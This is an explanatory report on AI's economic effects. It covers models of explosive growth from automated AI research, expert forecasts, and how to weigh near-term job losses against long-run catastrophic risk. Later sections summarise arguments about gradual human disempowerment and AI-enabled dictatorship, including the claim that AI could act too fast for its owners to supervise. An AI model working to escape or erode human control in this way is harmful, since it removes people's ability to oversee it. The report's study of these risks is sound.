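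*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies economies that are only partly automated, rather than the extreme case of full automation. Progress in one area of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years.

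Much of the gap between six years and Jones and Tonetti's 2060 reflects different assumptions about how soon AI can do research without people. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already taken over software research, while Jones and Tonetti let automation spread gradually from its historical level. The six-year figure also comes from what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, and Trammell's objection about dividing research among ever more workers may apply to it too.

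### How output buys more computing power

Another loop runs through money. Better AI earns more, the earnings buy chips, and the chips produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model of self-sustaining acceleration. The chips help in two ways, because companies can use them to train larger models and to run more experiments and more AI researchers. Progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the research loop and the two money loops add up to more than 1.

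Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated this version, but their figures can be used for a rough calibration. This requires estimating how much income rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimate depends on whose income is counted.

For the whole economy, executives expect AI to add 0.8% to their firms' output over three years. The index rises about 14 points a year, so the expected gain is about 0.02% per point. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or about 8% per point if better models caused all of the growth. The table combines these figures with the 9% gain in research effort per point and the elasticity of 6.5 used earlier. It assumes that chips make up two thirds of research inputs and that the stock of chips keeps pace with income, and it leaves out any benefit from extra data.

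| Loop | Strength, using the whole economy's income | Strength, using AI companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Income pays for larger training runs | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Income pays for experiments and AI researchers | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.59 | 1.45 |

The loop through national output is negligible for now, but the loop through company revenue could be large enough to matter. Neither the research loop nor the money loops would exceed 1 alone. The estimate for the revenue loop is an upper one, since the 9% is generous and revenue also grows when customers discover existing products. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of the money they spend from outside investors rather than customers, so the loop also depends on what investors expect, and it could continue through years of losses or stop abruptly.

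Company revenue, like spending on chips, can't outgrow the economy for long. Eventually, AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster, or the loop would weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility running "out of GDP".

### Objections to explosive growth

**Some tasks may resist automation.** This is the weak-link argument again, and the usual reply is that growth depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. With σ at 0.5 and automated tasks free, output doubles each time that share halves. If people did 10% of the original work one year, 5% the next and 2.5% the year after, output would double annually even though some work always remained for people. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. But the last tasks may be the slowest to automate because they are the hardest, and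 nobody knows which tasks those will be.

People can also find ways around a weak link. Farmers have always tilled the soil, but the ox and plough replaced hand tools, and the tractor replaced the ox. Jones and Tonetti count such changes as better ways of doing the same task. If AI instead found products that made a slow task unnecessary, the effective σ would be higher than past data suggest.

**Regulation could keep tasks for people.** If laws reserved a tenth of the economy for human workers who stayed in their present jobs, output could rise at most tenfold with σ at 0.5, which is a very distant limit. Restrictions on chips or electricity would limit output sooner, because every automated task depends on both. Opposition has already led to the cancellation of $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Countries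 with looser rules might also outgrow the rest, as in Hanson's economy.

**People may not want that much more.** App use stayed flat when AI tools increased the supply of software. Many people would also prefer a human judge, priest or musician, however capable the machine, so some of these jobs would become weak links because people chose to keep humans in them. Limited consumer demand would probably hold down measured growth, since spending would shift towards the services that had improved least. It would limit investment much less, because a company that wants more chips or a government that wants more weapons can keep building factories after consumers have all the gadgets they want. Industrial and military capacity could therefore grow much faster than living standards.

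**The physical world limits output**, but the ultimate limits are far away. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy in sunlight as people use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would take about 35 years to reach that level. Mines, power stations and factories take years to build, so they are more likely than the supply of sunlight to limit growth in its first years. Physical limits are therefore a strong objection to sudden explosive growth across the whole economy, but a weaker one to several decades of growth far above 2%.

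### Narrow and broad capabilities

All these models treat AI as a single technology that improves at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output but don't contribute to that improvement. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI became only slightly better at running a hotel or managing a building site.

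Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each algorithmic improvement adds to them. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 8 points to a measure of broad ability, the next adds 4, the next 2, and so on. The total gain can never exceed 16 points, even if the doublings come faster and faster. This might happen if existing training methods were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other work needed data that nobody had collected.

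Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, such as mathematics, games and parts of chemistry. Long-standing problems in mathematics might be solved one after another while messier fields made little progress. AI researchers might also keep improving benchmark scores without making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

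A narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one. A narrow system optimizing for a better score could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning after deployment. Other industries could use that algorithm straight away.

An intelligence explosion could therefore come before any obvious economic change. On the most optimistic estimate of research returns discussed earlier, algorithmic efficiency could rise a thousandfold in about 15 months, a period covered by five quarterly GDP figures. If software also became ten times as productive over two years, output would rise by 1.8% with σ at 0.5. That is slightly less than one extra percentage point of growth a year, which could look like an ordinary boom.

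GDP would capture some of what was happening, though it would be hard to interpret. New data centres count as investment, so they raise GDP whether or not the AI inside them proves useful. But GDP misses much of the benefit people get from cheap or free services. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people valued chatbots at substantially more than the companies earned from them.

### Research first or broad automation first

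Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, however, argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that deliberate research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, and that accumulating equipment and learning by producing things contribute a good deal. They also argued that research jobs require a very wide range of abilities, so AI that could do all of a researcher's work could do most other jobs too. They therefore thought AI would probably transform much of the economy before it fully automated research.

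Trammell and Korinek support their argument about value, finding that automating production has the more reliable effect on growth. The argument also fits the US economy, where research and development accounts for about 3.5% of output and employees' pay for more than half. But it doesn't settle which comes first. Automated AI research might add almost nothing to GDP for two years and still produce the systems that later automate everything else.

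The main disagreement is over the claim about abilities. So far, AI use has spread unusually quickly in AI research. AI writes most of the code at one leading company, while executives elsewhere use it for an average of an hour and a half a week. This is evidence that research will be automated first, though AI still struggles with difficult debugging and with choosing what to investigate. If those weaknesses come from the same missing abilities that keep AI from doing other jobs, Erdil and Barnett could still be right about full automation.

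Forecasters were sceptical of a rapid research-led acceleration when METR surveyed them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. They made these forecasts before most of the recent growth in AI's share of research work.

Which of two events happens first would show which view is right. One is a doubling of the rate of algorithmic progress, for example from threefold to ninefold a year, without faster growth in research staff or chips. The other is a sustained doubling of productivity growth outside the technology industry, from about 2% to 4% a year, along with AI doing a large share of paid work in many sectors. If algorithms accelerate first while the rest of the economy stays on trend, the idea of a narrow explosion is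 right. If productivity outside technology accelerates first while AI laboratories still need more and more people and chips to maintain their pace, Erdil and Barnett are right.

Researchers would have to measure algorithmic progress consistently, because current estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year. They would also need data that companies mostly keep private. Governments regularly publish productivity statistics, so under present reporting practices the public could see broad automation coming much more easily than an explosion in research.

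## Weighing near-term economic effects against long-run effects

A government may have to choose between helping workers whom AI displaces this year and reducing the chance of a far worse outcome that might never happen. It can compare the two by expected value, which multiplies the size of each benefit by the chance of achieving it. For effects on the far future, the calculation depends on the chance of making a difference and how long the difference would last, neither of which anyone can measure well.

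### A worked comparison

Suppose the government has $10 million. It could pay for a retraining programme that would make life substantially better for 2,000 people for five years each, for a total of 10,000 better years. If the programme has an 80% chance of working, its expected value is 8,000 better years.

Or it could pay for work to prevent a dictatorship that would use AI to stay in power and make life worse for eight billion people, by the same amount per person. The table shows how the expected number of better years depends on the chance that the money prevents the dictatorship and on how long the dictatorship would otherwise last.

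| Chance that $10 million prevents it | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 80,000 | 800,000 | 80 million |
| One in 100 million | 800 | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| One in ten billion | 8 | 80 | 8,000 |

The two options tie whenever the chance multiplied by the number of years equals one in a million. Mistakes about retraining matter much less. If retraining helped three times as many people, the two ties in the table would break and the other seven comparisons would stay the same.

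In the top row, prevention is worth ten times as much as retraining even if the dictatorship would have lasted only a decade, so someone with no interest in the far future could still choose prevention. In the bottom row, the dictatorship would have to last 10,000 years for prevention to be worth as much as retraining.

People can disagree about which row is right. An optimist might think that the danger is 5% and that $10 billion of work would cut it to 4.5%. If every dollar had the same effect, $10 million would cut the danger by five in a million. A sceptic might put the danger at 1% and expect the $10 billion to remove only a thousandth of that danger, so $10 million would cut it by one in 100 million. These estimates differ by a factor of 500, and no experiment could show who is right.

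The first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, so the best choice also depends on what everyone else is funding. This favours spending some money on both near-term economic effects and long-run effects.

### Objections to multiplying

In expected-value reasoning, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh the needs of people who could be helped now. Ignoring any chance below some threshold would prevent this, but the answer would then depend on how people divide up the work. Ten thousand projects that each reduce a danger by one in a million would together reduce it by one percentage point, yet the threshold could exclude every one of them. It makes more sense to ask how likely the danger is and what the whole effort could achieve. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome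 such as human extinction at 5%, which is only an opinion but is not a tiny probability.

Not knowing an action's distant consequences is harder to deal with. Warnings about powerful AI, for example, might lead governments to regulate it or to race for it. If a project has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help. If we don't know whether the chance of helping is above 50%, we can't tell whether the expected benefit is positive.

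Defenders of long-run work reply that retraining has unknown distant effects too, since it changes who moves where, who has children and who wins elections. Our ignorance is a reason to prefer retraining only if those effects roughly cancel out and the effects of long-run work don't. People who focus on the long run can also choose actions useful in many possible futures, such as gathering information or avoiding irreversible decisions. This argument supports requiring companies to report what their AI does, but it is a poor defence of helping a particular country get superintelligence first.

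A different objection is that we owe more to people who are alive now, especially those we have harmed. A company whose software wrongly rejects a job applicant owes that applicant a remedy, even if the same money might do more good in the distant future. Expected-value calculations leave out who caused a harm or made a promise.

Duties like this limit what a government or company may neglect, but meeting them rarely takes its whole budget. People alive now would also be among the first victims of a catastrophe. Suppose the dictatorship would last 10,000 years, people alive today would live under it for the first 50, and everyone born later counts for only a hundredth as much. The total is then equal to about 150 years instead of 10,000. Prevention would still be worth about 150 times as much as retraining at a one in a million chance, and slightly more than retraining at one in 100 million.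 At one in ten billion, it would be worth far less.

### The case for putting present harms first

Many people who give priority to present harms would reject the comparison because it sets documented harms against guesses. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*) and called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for example, wants to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative, and says it distracts from things that matter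 now.

Critics also distrust the people giving the warnings. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. A commentator in The Wire asks why the people building AI are the ones raising the alarm, and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI companies far less than fixing the harms they already cause. *Nature*'s editors add that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

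Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claims about cause and effect. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Many academics and members of civil society who don't have an executive's financial interest in AI have signed warnings about extinction. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the review is not neutral. Still, the critics have not shown that the warnings caused the effects they describe, and a warning can be correct even if the person giving it benefits.

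The best argument for focusing on present harms is that people can learn from results, and this argument doesn't depend on the claim about distraction. A regulator can check whether a rule reduced discrimination in hiring, then improve the rule or drop it. If a dictatorship never arises, nobody can check whether a project prevented it, so money could go to useless work for decades without anyone noticing.

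### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants in each main group read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed between groups in subject but not in writing style. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

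The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. "Significant" means the result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
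| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Only the last row supports the distraction claim at all, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

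*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from these results that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, while critics are mostly worried about institutions. A parliament has a fixed number of hearing days, and a foundation that pays for one project can't spend the same money on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Counting hearings, grants and regulatory staff before and after the public warnings of 2023 would test the distraction claim better.

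Gilardi himself draws a more modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think near-term economic effects can't be fully separated from long-run effects, because economic change could decide the long-run future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI capability never jumps suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

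The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and governments need them to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms make coffee, for instance, because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI does the work, that income goes to the owners of AI unless a government redistributes it, and firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

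Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse orders or side with protesters, and officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, a country that gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil and can therefore ignore its citizens.

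A simple example shows how much workers' leverage over the government could shrink. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, workers receive 60, and the government taxes all income at the same rate. A strike that halves workers' income costs the government at least 30% of its revenue, and more if machines stand idle. Now suppose AI triples output while labour's share falls to 10%. Workers receive 30 units out of 300, and the same strike costs the government only 5% of its revenue.

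Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps a human army may fall behind its rivals. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement. The fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI might be an early sign of this, although its causes are disputed.

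Culture could change in the same way. Ideologies have always needed living followers, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out. If AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves, that limit would disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state behaves. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more. Strong GDP growth could hide either outcome for years.

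The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path from lost jobs to lost autonomy, and concludes that much of managing the risk would involve meeting people's social and economic needs. But people would then rely on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to politics, and citizens would need some other way to make sure that the payments continued.

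The present harms that critics emphasise could also accumulate into a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a path in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until a crisis causes it to collapse. On this view, work on privacy or misinformation also addresses long-run risk.

Economic growth may also bring superintelligence closer, because revenue from ordinary work pays for more chips. Genewein and colleagues add that if today's AI work became a cheap commodity, the tasks that still needed people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

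### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like these treat society as almost passive. They include only feedback loops that make the danger worse, and leave out the people who would strike, vote for bans, form movements or fight. He takes military history to suggest that technology makes new actions possible but people decide whether to take them. He also thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause severe social upheaval before any such system exists, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

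Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so each failed attempt to resist would make the next one harder. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Opposition has already stopped some American data centres, even though most people haven't lost any income to AI. Jedlička's objection makes a gradual, peaceful loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't make the future safer, because a violent conflict over AI could also end in a lasting dictatorship.

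The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but have a lot of political influence through their votes. However, those democracies still need working-age people to collect taxes, run elections and enforce the law. No country has tested whether voting rights would survive if nobody's work were needed.

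If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, some people would stay in control, and the danger would be extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for even its owners to supervise. They also doubt that ownership would protect people for long, citing English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. But those landowners lost power over several generations and mostly stayed rich, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

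The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, but it quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. This is one person's judgement, and it is ten times the median of 5% in the survey of machine-learning researchers.

### What expert panels expect

The most detailed economic forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants first forecast how the American economy would develop, then how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

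In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people were at the time of the survey. Economists gave a 61% probability to the two scenarios combined and 14% to the rapid one alone. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish a week's work, but this doesn't yet meet the moderate standard, because time horizons usually refer to success on only half of attempts.

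Even so, the median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% in every group, only slightly above official projections. With rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% in 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, calculates that this would make the economy 25% larger by then than 2.5% growth would. In this scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI causing around half of the fall, or ten million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

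These forecasts are far below the explosive growth that some models predict under full automation. Economists gave an 80% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would be between 1% and 7%. That range includes both stagnation and a boom, but not an economy that doubles every few years. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of chips and energy.

Disagreement between the groups was much smaller than disagreement within them. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how quickly AI would improve. Better benchmarks alone are therefore unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

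A survey of AI researchers shows a similar gap between what AI can do and what happens in the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a median date of 2047 for human-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than those in a survey from the previous year. Because the forecasts changed so much in a year, they are a weak basis for dismissing either near-term economic effects or long-run effects.

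Neither panel directly forecast how long the effects would last. GDP growth of 3.5% is compatible with a healthy democracy or a permanent dictatorship. Some economists in the panel mentioned war, social collapse or existential risk when explaining their forecasts, and a few respondents who expected high growth pointed out that the United States might no longer exist, but an average growth rate conveys very little of this.

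### Policies that help with both, and where they conflict

The table compares some of the main proposals. The entries are judgements, and several depend on how a government designs the policy.

| Policy | Near-term benefit | Possible long-run benefit | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on how much work AI does | Earlier warning of job losses | Earlier warning of an explosion or of lost human influence | Business secrets |
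| Emergency plans for mass job losses | Faster help for workers | Less chaos for someone to exploit | Officials' time |
| Retraining | Helps people find new jobs | Small once AI can do those jobs too | Money |
| Taxes on AI revenue that pay for incomes | Less poverty | Keeps spending power with people, but makes them depend on the state | Investment |
| Human judges, police and soldiers | Keeps some jobs | Keeps people who can refuse unlawful orders | Cost, and rivals who automate |
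| Limits on the pace of AI research | More time for workers to adapt | More time for safety work | Delayed benefits |
| Public spending to speed up AI | Slightly higher growth | Earlier benefits, but less time to prepare | Speed |

Among inexpensive measures, reporting helps most with both near-term and long-run concerns. Chan and colleagues suggest going further by placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as American nuclear and banking regulators supervise their industries. Kulveit and colleagues would add measures of human influence, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of large corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Statisticians could collect these figures alongside ordinary data on jobs and wages.

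Retraining has the support of 72% of economists. In the rapid scenario, economists expect it to bring 2.76 million more people into the labour force. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that an American programme for workers affected by foreign trade shortened unemployment by over three months and raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers could move to jobs that still needed people. Economists see only a 10% chance that the government will adopt the policy.

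Economists on the panel expected retraining to add about 0.2 percentage points to growth, the same as a programme that would spend about $120 billion a year on accelerating AI. If those estimates are right, anyone who worries about the long run should prefer retraining, because it offers the same growth without reducing the time left to prepare.

The public supports broader measures more than economists do. A job guarantee has the support of 57% of the public and 14% of economists, while a universal basic income has the support of 48% and 37%. Economists expect a basic income to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points. That would be a drawback while the economy still needs those workers, but would matter much less if AI could do their jobs.

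Near-term and long-run effects conflict most sharply over whether to slow AI down. Suppose that a one-year delay costs a $30 trillion economy 2% of its output for that year, or $600 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 100 years of output. The delay would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. That seems a small reduction to require, but the calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for new medicines, and the delay might achieve nothing if other countries kept developing AI.

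Rules that keep people in important jobs have a similar weakness. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least power. They therefore expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps and call for international coordination.

Governments have a reason to start on some long-run protections now, because workers and taxpayers may lose leverage as AI replaces them. They can more easily demand legal rights, shares in AI companies or limits on automated policing while employers and governments still need them. Waiting for mass unemployment would provide clearer evidence of the problem, but the people affected would have less power to address it.
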